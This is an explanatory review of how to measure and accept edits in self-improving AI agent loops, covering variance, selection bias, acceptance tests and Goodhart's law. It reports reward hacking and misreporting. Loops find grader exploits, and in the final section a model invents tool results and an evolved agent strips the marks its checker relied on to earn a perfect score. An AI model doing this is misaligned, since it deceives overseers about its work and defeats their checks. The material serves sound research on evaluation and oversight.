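Halving the lead quadruples the number of runs needed. The table gives the number of runs per method that Zeng and colleagues calculate for four benchmarks: SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks), OfficeQA, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and Terminal-Bench. The last column assumes that researchers test each finished agent so many times that only τ² remains.

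| Benchmark | Lead of 1.2 points | Lead of 3.4 points | Lead of 6.6 points | Lead of 3.4 points, many tests per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

Retesting helps most on Terminal-Bench, where evaluation noise makes up most of the variance. It reduces the number of runs required from 23 to 3. ALFWorld still requires 9 runs with retesting, because separate runs there produce agents of noticeably different quality.

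For fixed agents, the formula applies with τ² = 0. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. The formula gives the same numbers for evaluation noise of 1.5 points.

Even a study that is large for this field can miss a useful improvement. Lehmann and Vahdati studied 27 harnesses and found that the average score on games not used in the revisions rose by 2.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 7.35. The design could reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points or more, so the result is compatible with either no average benefit or a worthwhile one. Some individual harnesses changed much more than the average. When Lehmann and Vahdati retested three of them, they confirmed a gain of about 31 points in one and a loss of about 17 in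 another, but the change in the third was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What published comparisons can show

Zeng and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on a far larger scale than any earlier study of such methods. They tested seven improvement methods with six models on the four benchmarks in the table, though not in every combination. Four of the methods edit text. SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill write skill documents (instructions for particular kinds of work), GEPA rewrites prompts, and ReasoningBank stores lessons in memory. The other three, HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE, edit the harness. For each combination tested, the researchers ran the method 8 or 16 times and tested every finished agent 8 or 16 times, for a total of 1,030 improvement runs and over 2.1 million test trajectories.

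They then compared pairs of methods, or a method and the unedited agent, on the same model and benchmark. In 217 of 341 pairs, the gap between the averages was smaller than one standard deviation of the gap between single runs. With gaps this small, a second run of each could easily reverse the order.

Across 171 results in nine papers, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads ranged from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one improvement run.

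Zeng and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often a typical results table would rank the best method first. For each of the four text-editing methods, they drew one finished agent and one of its test scores at random, then ranked the methods and compared the result with the ranking from all the data. The best method came first 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, 51% on OfficeQA, 67% on SpreadsheetBench and 73% on ALFWorld, compared with 25% for guessing.

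The 33% partly reflects how small the gains were. On Terminal-Bench, the best method beat the unedited agent by only 1.0 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 3.6 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. When methods are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one makes little difference to performance, and a method that was ten points better would stand out much more often. The simulation is strong evidence against trusting small leads but provides little evidence about large ones.

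In the same survey, the median gain over the unedited agent was 9.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance than a method's lead over its rivals. But a gain larger than chance variation can still be an evaluation artefact, and Zeng and colleagues trace most of the largest gains to flaws in the evaluation.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

The calculations so far assume that nobody looked at the scores before choosing which agents to compare. A self-editing loop uses the scores to choose, and the candidate with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky.

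Suppose the loop tests ten candidates once each, all with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 56%, which is 6 points above its true rate. Its expected score on a second test is 50%. If the loop reports the winner's first score as progress, the reported gain is due to chance.

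Real candidates do differ, so part of a winner's lead may be genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If the true quality of the candidates has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, and the noise in each score is independent, the winner's score overstates its quality by

(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where h² = s²/(s² + e²).

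The factor κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. The example sets s to zero, which gives the 6 points. If the candidates' true quality also had a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner would appear to lead the average candidate by 8.7 points, and half of that lead would be real.

Hu and Tang checked this with loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics. Each round produced four rewrites, and the researchers also scored candidates on 600 tasks the loop never used. When the loop used 16 tasks to pick a winner, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites held up on the 600. In a further study, which they preregistered, the loops used the same selection tasks in every round. The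 final score on those tasks exceeded accuracy on the 600 by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Selecting for lucky scores also distorts comparisons between methods. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used search methods to design harnesses for competition mathematics and scored each design on three passes through the problems. Asking a model for many independent designs and keeping the best appeared to beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search system. When the researchers tested the chosen designs ten times each, the validation scores of both methods fell and the difference between them disappeared.

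### Can a loop recognise a useful edit?

Zeng and colleagues argue that a loop stalls because its evaluation cannot identify the model's useful edits, rather than because the model proposes none. They call this the Resolution Hypothesis, and define resolution as the smallest true improvement that an evaluation can reliably distinguish from noise.

The researchers first checked whether useful edits exist. A model wrote 100 skills after studying runs on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, and an agent tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks. A randomly chosen skill gave a success rate of 49.2%. Choosing the best of the 100 for each task raised the estimated rate to 61.8%. But choosing the highest of 100 noisy estimates produces an apparent gain even when the skills are identical, so they simulated that case and got 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are the evidence that some skills really were better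 for some tasks. Changing one assumption of the statistical model gave figures from 2.2 to 6.4 points, and the lowest was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

They also point to the best single skill, which scored 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average over 160 attempts can have a standard error of up to 4 points, and the luckiest of 100 identical skills could then score as much as 10 points above the mean. The comparison with simulated identical skills is the better test, and it supports the modest claim that useful edits exist but most of the apparent difference between edits is noise.

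The second experiment tested whether common selection methods could find the useful skills, using another 100 skills and 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. For each task, the researchers gave a selector one attempt with each skill and judged its choices by the remaining attempts. No method was reliably better than chance at picking the better of two skills. Selecting by whether the attempt passed identified the better skill 49.7% of the time. The selection rules from SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used two attempts, were right 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the full record of the attempt were right between 45% and 49%.

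This test was hard because each skill got only a single pass or fail, so many pairs tied and the selector had to break the ties at random. A real loop has more information because it adds up results over many tasks. The third experiment therefore matters more, since it examined loops as people actually run them. Zeng and colleagues recovered every version of the agent produced in eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA with each of two models. They then retested all 119 versions on the same 18 validation tasks, with about eight attempts per task instead of the original one.

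Recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs, but retesting on the same tasks showed changes of only +0.4 to −3.2 points. Poor transfer to new tasks therefore cannot explain the difference. The loops had accepted lucky scores round after round while the agents stayed about as good as before or became slightly worse. Although all runs started from the same agent, the standard deviation in true quality between runs was 2 to 5 points by the final round.

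Zeng and colleagues tested whether reducing noise in validation scores leads to better agents. In 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, they scored each candidate on the average of 16 attempts per validation task instead of one. The mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. In the original loops, an ordinary candidate would sometimes get a lucky score of around 80% and become the incumbent. Later candidates could not beat that score, so the loop stopped improving within four rounds. Averaging removed most of these misleadingly high scores, but it required 16 times as many validation attempts. Zeng and colleagues give no margin of error for the three-point rise in the mean, and the best of the 16 agents was itself selected using noisy scores.

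The loops tested by Hu and Tang were short of good proposals as well as good measurements. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and somewhat stronger models did little better. Larger selection sets led to better final instructions for classifying questions but not for school mathematics. Which shortage matters more may depend on what the agent edits, which model writes the edits and how much room the starting version leaves for improvement.

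### When the order of tasks matters

An agent that learns as it works has another source of variation. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that edit only their memory. The agents wrote notes after each web-browsing task in a series and used them on later tasks. The two methods studied were Agent Workflow Memory, which records procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank. The reported score covers the whole series, including the early tasks when the memory is nearly empty, so it does not measure the performance of a frozen final agent.

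With GPT-5-mini, adding memory increased the standard deviation of scores across three runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The variance decomposition predicts an increase because each run builds its own memory, which adds τ² to the evaluation noise. But three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and the pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and only 5 of 12 with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

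A chance event can affect later tasks in a run. In one case, a map website failed to load, so an agent estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance between two coordinates. The answer passed, and the agent saved the trick in its memory. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent reused the trick on later tasks.

The average gains were small. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory. If memory had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.23. With six runs instead of three, this probability fell to 0.07, which is suggestive but still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

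These runs all used the benchmark's default order, in which the early tasks tend to be easier. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two different ways, ReasoningBank scored on average 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Repeating runs in the default order would not have revealed this. On VisualWebArena, where tasks require looking at images, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead in both shuffled orders. The loss on WebArena shrank by 31% when the memory-writing model was told how the evaluator scored each task, which actions had failed and what the environment did not allow. These agents did not edit their own code, so the study cannot show whether harness edits depend on task order in the same way.

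### When the scoring is exact

Zeng and colleagues tested individual edits only on Terminal-Bench, and they tested the two pools of skills with only one model. A loop may be able to pick out good edits more easily on other benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues also left out programs that run without the model, such as code for a graphics processor or the Atari policies described earlier. If such programs always give the same output for the same input, σ² is zero on a fixed set of inputs, and one test of each program is enough to compare two of them on those inputs.

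The run-to-run variance τ² remains, because the model still writes different programs in different searches. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing circles into a square, where a computer can score each answer exactly. With expert hints in the prompt, all three searches reached the same best result, but with a minimal prompt only one of three did. *EVIL* (2026) repeated a search for prediction programs with five random seeds and found moderate variation, generally small compared with the gaps between methods. Comparing search methods therefore still takes repeated searches, even when exact scoring makes it easy to tell which of two programs did better.

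## How should the loop decide whether to keep an edit?

The most common acceptance rule keeps a candidate if it scores higher than the current version on the validation tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance. Each comparison is in effect a significance test with a very lenient threshold, and the loop runs many of them on the same few tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons.

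Suppose an edit to the bug-fixing agent has no effect. If 26% of the 50 bugs change result between two runs, as in the robot tests, the edited version will still beat the current version about 44% of the time. A loop that reran both versions in every round would accept about 13 out of 30 such edits.

Requiring significance at the 5% level helps, but thirty independent tests of worthless edits would still produce at least one false acceptance 79% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with thirty tests each edit would have to be significant at the 0.17% level. Few useful edits could meet that threshold on 50 bugs, and the number of tests in an open-ended loop is not known in advance.

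Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that such corrections assume the hypotheses were chosen independently of the data. But in a self-editing loop, the proposer writes the tenth edit after learning how the first nine scored, so that edit may fit the quirks of these 50 bugs.

### Limiting what a score reveals

One remedy is to tell the proposer less about the result of each check. Dwork and colleagues show why this works by counting the possible sequences of results. If each check returns only a yes or a no, k checks can produce at most 2ᵏ sequences, so a given proposer can arrive at no more than 2ᵏ different candidates. If the score of any one fixed candidate is badly wrong with probability β, the score of the candidate the proposer offers is badly wrong with probability at most 2ᵏβ.

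Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the number of validation tasks needed. Measuring one fixed candidate to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 185 tasks. After 30 yes-or-no answers, the same guarantee takes about 1,225. If the loop may accept at most three of the 30 candidates, only 4,526 histories are possible and about 605 tasks are enough. These worst-case figures show that a validation set can be reused for more checks when the loop accepts few edits and gives the proposer no other information about the set. A proposer that reads full traces of the validation tasks learns far more than one bit from each check.

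*The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, also from 2015, turns the idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. An analyst may explore a training set freely but can query the holdout set only through Thresholdout. For each query, it compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus random noise. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much an answer can reveal about any single record.

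Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and an ordinary holdout, then built a classifier from them. Its accuracy on the same holdout was 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four points.

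Hardt (2015), in a blog post also called *The reusable holdout*, warns that the benchmarks companies use to test internal system improvements can become unreliable in the same way. But the algorithm needs a large holdout. The experiment used 10,000 examples, and the number of times an analyst can safely use the holdout grows roughly with the square of its size. In a holdout of 50 bugs, each bug is worth two percentage points, so noise large enough to hide one bug would also hide many real gains.

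Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only if the score beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the reported score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of five points, the best score can rise only about twenty times however many entries arrive, so relatively few sequences of reported scores are possible. After k entries on n examples, the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow like √(k/n).

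To compare the Ladder with an ordinary leaderboard, Blum and Hardt submitted sets of random answers for 4,000 hidden labels, kept those that scored at least 50% and combined them by majority vote. The combined answers were still no better than chance on other data, but the ordinary leaderboard scored them well above 50%. The Ladder's estimate had only a small bias. Reusing a test set does not always distort scores this much. On 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating competition, the two methods produced almost the same ranking because the competitors had overfitted very little.

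Greedy acceptance is roughly the Ladder without a margin, and adding a margin is an easy improvement. But the Ladder guarantees only that the announced best score is close to the true score. It does not limit how often an accepted edit is worthless. The margin is also hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it from how much two entries' results differ on individual examples.

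### Betting on each task

PACE, published in June 2026, also compares two versions task by task. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, so neither benefits from an easier sample. PACE ignores tasks that both solve or both fail, because they don't help show which version is better. It counts a task that only the candidate solves as a win, and one that only the incumbent solves as a loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is no more likely than a loss.

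PACE keeps a running total E, which starts at 1. After each win or loss, it updates the total to

E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)),

where w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With the default λ = 0.5, a win multiplies E by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The total behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes half of it each time on the candidate winning. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

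If wins and losses are equally likely, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that E ever reaches 20 to at most 5%. Because this limit applies throughout the run, PACE can check after every task and stop early without breaking its guarantee. An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at a sample whose size the researcher fixed beforehand, and checking it after every task would raise the error rate.

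Suppose the bug-fixing agent's rise from 20 to 24 consists of seven wins and three losses. E ends at 1.5⁷ × 0.5³ = 2.1. Even if all seven wins came first, E would peak at 17.1, which is too low for PACE to accept the edit. The same gain from four wins and no losses would give only 5.1. Eight straight wins give 25.6, so PACE accepts the edit immediately. After a single early loss, the candidate needs ten wins. An accepted candidate must therefore be at least eight bugs ahead at some point, which is 16 percentage points on a set of 50.

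ZayxShawn tested PACE with small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems under an editable system prompt. The acceptance rule used 40 problems to decide whether to keep an edit. An accepted edit counted as a false acceptance if it did not raise accuracy on a separate set of 120 problems.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. Over five runs with each of two models, greedy acceptance kept 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful instruction and used about 18% fewer evaluations. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. A conventional paired test on a fixed number of problems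 did as well as PACE, so the betting procedure's only advantage over that test was the option to stop early.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the smallest model. PACE accepted about one edit in three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest.

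These results show that PACE rejects noise and can find an improvement of more than 50 points, but most harness edits have much smaller effects. ZayxShawn also used a milder harmful instruction, where removing it improved the score by about 18 points. In that test, PACE gained 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false.

The default stake is itself a problem for smaller gains. Suppose a useful edit wins 60% of the tasks on which the two versions differ, and they differ on a quarter of all tasks, for a true gain of five points. Each loss takes half the money, which outweighs the gains from the wins, so E tends to shrink. PACE then has less than an even chance of ever accepting the edit, however many tasks it uses. A smaller stake would fix this, but evidence for large gains would build up more slowly.

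The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so thirty worthless candidates could produce 1.5 false acceptances on average. If the proposer has learned to suit the 40 problems, its edits will truly improve results on those problems, so the test can accept an edit that helps nowhere else. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reuse across a whole run as an empirical question.

### Counting what an edit breaks

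An edit that fixes seven bugs and breaks three is worse for some users than one that fixes four and breaks none, although both raise the score by four. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, published in September, give losses extra weight. Let w be the number of wins, ℓ the number of losses and n the number of tasks that the incumbent solves. SAGE accepts an edit only if

w − λℓ > 0, p < α and ℓ/n ≤ τ.

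The setting λ, which is at least 1, is the number of wins needed to offset one loss (it is unrelated to the stake in PACE). The setting τ caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break, and α is the significance level. The p-value is the probability of at least w wins in w + ℓ independent trials, each won with probability λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, each trial is a fair coin flip. With λ = 2, accepting an edit requires evidence that it wins more than two thirds of the time. If all three settings are 1, SAGE reduces to greedy acceptance.

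SAGE evaluates all the validation tasks before it decides, so unlike PACE it cannot stop early, but it needs less evidence than PACE to accept an edit when λ = 1. The table compares them on a few results, using the final totals for PACE. PACE would accept nine wins and one loss if the first eight results were all wins.

| Wins and losses | PACE total (accepts at 20) | SAGE p-value, λ = 1 | SAGE p-value, λ = 2 |
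|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 5.1 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| 5 and 0 | 7.6 | 0.031 | 0.132 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.363 | 0.741 |
| 7 and 3 | 2.1 | 0.172 | 0.559 |
| 8 and 0 | 25.6 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 9 and 1 | 19.2 | 0.011 | 0.104 |

Wang, Xia and colleagues compared SAGE with the greedy rule of SkillOpt, a method that edits an agent's skill document. They tested both on five benchmarks with four models, using the same proposer, number of proposed edits and token budget. SAGE broke fewer of the tasks the agent had been solving in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, for example, edits that the greedy rule accepted broke 42.8% of those tasks, while edits that SAGE accepted broke none.

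Final scores were higher with SAGE than with greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. A version that compared tasks individually but skipped the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points, so looking at which tasks an edit breaks seems to matter more here than the test. Wang, Xia and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, which can be large on OfficeQA, so each individual gain is uncertain, but luck is much less likely to explain all 20. Because greedy acceptance can make an agent worse, the 8.7 points do not show how far SAGE improved on the unedited agent.

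Like PACE, SAGE limits errors only for one comparison at a time and reuses its validation tasks throughout the run.

### An error budget for a whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test and limit the chance of any false acceptance over the entire run. If that limit is δ, the test for the kth candidate has an allowed error rate of

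αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

These allowances add up to at most δ, no matter how long the run lasts. With δ = 5%, the first candidate gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. Under PACE's betting rule, the tenth candidate would have to reach a total of 2,200, which takes 19 straight wins instead of eight. The guarantee also requires every test to be valid given all the earlier results. Drawing new tasks after freezing each candidate meets this requirement, but reusing the 50 bugs generally does not.

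Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted one setting of a numerical integration routine over 40 rounds. Keeping any change that looked better on eight examples let in at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The rule with a run-level budget let in none and ended with a higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at the 5% level, without a run-level budget, also let in none and used fewer evaluations than the rule with the budget.

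In simulations with other mixtures of good and bad edits, the run-level budget cut the share of runs with any false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of ineffective rather than harmful edits. It also rejected more of the useful edits, and the final agents were worse in all four settings. A run-level budget therefore seems worth using mainly when a mistaken edit would be hard to undo.

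In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built an agent around tests with a fixed error budget, but left the test for harness edits out of the live coding experiments because it took too long. Sengupta also considers it unproved that the tests' guarantees hold when the agent generates its own proposals and data.

### When the test differs from real use

Even a perfect statistical test can show only whether the candidate does better on the evaluation. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, argues that choosing a successor requires both fresh paired evaluations with an error budget and a separate allowance for the mismatch between evaluation and deployment.

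Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study one cause of this mismatch, which is that other agents respond to the new policy. Let V(π) be the score that a cheap test gives to policy π, and let J(π) be its value in use after its surroundings have responded to it. For a candidate π′, the two measures of improvement are

Δ_V = V(π′) − V(π) and Δ* = J(π′) − J(π).

Improvement fidelity is how well Δ_V preserves the sign and order of Δ* for the edits the loop actually proposes. A test can be accurate for policies in general and still have low improvement fidelity. For example, a test that ranks a thousand policies correctly except for swapping two neighbours has nearly perfect overall accuracy. But if the proposer keeps suggesting a move from the better neighbour to the worse one, the test will approve that edit every time.

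Realistic tests are more informative but often too expensive to run on every candidate. The method PIVOT-KG decides where to use them:

1. It scores every candidate with the cheap test.
2. It estimates how far each cheap score is likely to be from the value in use, with a statistical model fitted to earlier cases where both were available.
3. For each candidate, it calculates how much a realistic test would be expected to improve the final choice per unit of cost.
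4. It tests the candidate with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats until the budget runs out.
5. It chooses the candidate with the highest estimated improvement, or keeps the incumbent if none is expected to be better.

If three candidates show gains of 10, 9 and 1 points on a quick evaluation, with similar uncertainty, further testing of either of the first two could easily change the choice, while testing the third further would probably be wasted. The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged testing, by contrast, favours agents with the highest scores so far.

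Wang, Yuan and colleagues used three games to test how often the quick and realistic measures disagree. Two were simplified versions of poker, Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and the slightly larger Leduc poker. The third, from the Melting Pot collection, was a repeated stag hunt, in which players gain most by cooperating but can choose a safer, smaller reward alone. Each game supplied 30 held-out decisions, each with a fixed set of candidate policies. In the realistic test, the other players could adapt.

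In 51 of the 90 decisions, none of the quick test's top-ranked options was among the best once other players had responded. In a separate set of Leduc games, only 2.5% of apparent improvements became losses when opponents had one step to respond, but 51.7% did when they had eight.

PIVOT-KG's benefit depended on the game. Wang, Yuan and colleagues compared it with spreading realistic tests uniformly across the options, and measured regret, the difference in value between the best available option and the chosen one. With two tests per decision, PIVOT-KG reduced regret from 0.046 to 0.009 in Leduc poker but made almost no difference in Kuhn poker (0.058 against 0.056). In the stag hunt, regret fell from 1.74 to 0.84, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero (−0.78 to 3.40). In another stag-hunt condition, with five tests and less time for other players to adapt, PIVOT-KG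 did worse than uniform testing.

The clearest success was in a driving simulator with eight candidates and four realistic tests, where regret fell from 0.0435 to 0.0055. Two earlier driving experiments with two tests each showed no clear difference. All the "realistic" tests were simulations, and none involved coding agents. A software bug does not adapt to the agent that repairs it, so the 51 out of 90 figure is not an estimate of how often coding benchmarks are misleading.

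### What no acceptance rule can guarantee

In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove that any automatic check that always finishes with a yes or a no will, for some incumbent and candidate, either accept a candidate that is not an improvement or reject one that is. They treat agents as programs. A program has a true score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise.

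The proof starts from an incumbent p with a score of 0 and builds a candidate q that defeats a given check. The candidate contains the check's code and runs it on the pair (p, q). Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. If the check accepts q, then q outputs 0, so the check has accepted a program that is no better than p. If the check rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the check has rejected a real improvement.

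Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, the 1950s result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs in general compute. They extend the argument to a search that only has to find one improvement among a proposer's suggestions, and to randomised checks that may be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the check secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but it still exists. A check can easily meet one guarantee without the other by rejecting everything or accepting everything.

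The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible programs, so it does not imply that useful checks are impossible or that any particular loop will fail. It also no longer applies once running time and the number of candidates are limited. Suppose the score counts only what a program outputs within T steps, and the proposer can offer at most B candidates, each produced within a time limit. The check can then run every candidate for T steps and return one that beats the incumbent, if any does. The self-referring candidate would have to run the whole check inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

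The drawback is that the guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how far this can diverge from the true score. Suppose an incumbent can solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for any to count. Each edit makes the agent solve one more task within the limit and stop solving another altogether. After five edits, the score under the time limit has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve with enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Each time, the check was right that the limited score had improved. SICA's five-minute limit per task could in principle reward the same kind of edit.

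Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating the agent with a longer one, which would reveal the lost tasks. It is an open question how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these re-evaluations.

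## Can the score rise because the evaluator is flawed?

The acceptance rules in the previous section test whether a candidate really scores higher than the incumbent. A candidate can pass even the strictest rule and still be no better at the task, because the evaluator may give credit for the wrong thing. Retesting will not reveal this, since the higher score is reproducible.

In SpreadsheetBench, an agent edits a workbook and a grader compares the resulting cells with a reference. Zeng and colleagues found that one released version of the grader read the cells without recalculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. An agent failed if it wrote a correct formula but passed if it computed the answer in Python and typed in the number. Adding one instruction to write values instead of formulas raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5% to 62.5%.

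Noisy loops often miss ordinary improvements, but they easily find an edit like this. Judging by the noise on the larger test set, the difference between two scores on the 39-task validation set has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The edit added 30 points, far more than that, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found it. After the researchers repaired the grader, the same instruction still added about 6 points, because the software that recalculated the workbooks could not evaluate some formulas. But that gain is only two or three tasks out of 39, and just 2 of 12 agents from new runs wrote values instead of formulas.

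Most edits that really improve the agent fix one kind of failure and help on a few tasks. An edit that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can raise scores on nearly every task, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring edits will tend to keep it. A very large gain is therefore a reason to check the evaluator for flaws.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it. Someone who cannot observe G keeps whatever has M ≥ c, for some threshold c. In a self-editing loop, G is the agent's true quality, M is its measured score and c is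 roughly the incumbent's score. The paper distinguishes four ways this selection can go wrong.

Regressional Goodhart can occur with any imperfect metric. If the metric M equals the goal G plus random error, selecting for a high M also selects for high error. For example, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring of ten equally good candidates is keeping the luckiest one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and treats it as the easiest variant to handle because one can estimate how much a high score overstates quality and discount it.

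In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Answers to SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, count as correct only if they match the reference exactly, and concise answers match more often. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-5.4 nano to write only the shortest span that answers the question. Its exact-match score rose by 8.9 points, but the model sometimes kept the wrong part of the answer. When the researchers graded by meaning, the instruction lowered the score by 2.0 points.

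Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve results by raising a metric that correlates with success but does not cause it. Zeng and colleagues suggest supplementing pass-or-fail scores with checks of intermediate behaviour, such as whether an agent runs a test after editing a file, but warn that an agent can pass more of these checks without solving more tasks. Successful runs may contain more testing only because the agent had understood the bug and had a fix worth testing. In that case, an edit to the agent that forces a test run after every file change would raise the metric without fixing more bugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If long answers tend to be good because they are informative, making an answer longer does not necessarily improve it.

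Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A self-editing loop is similar because the researchers choose the score and the proposer writes edits to raise it.

The harm from optimising a flawed metric depends on how far the metric can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal, and that harm is more likely when the tail is long. Self-editing loops may well have long tails, since most edits raise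 the score by a few points at best, while a rare shortcut raises it by thirty.

### An agent that defeated its check

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false reports of tool use. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the harness marked real tool calls in its records, and a checker searched the model's own text for the same marks, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points on each of three tasks, partly for avoiding false reports and partly for actually using tools.

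Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as detecting and deleting invented tool results. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after two edits, but it still made false reports. It had stopped writing the marks the checker depended on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored code changes as well as scores, and their archive recorded which edit had produced each agent. This record showed that the edit behind the perfect score had removed the marks. By score alone, the agent that cheated ranked above the one that had partly solved the problem.

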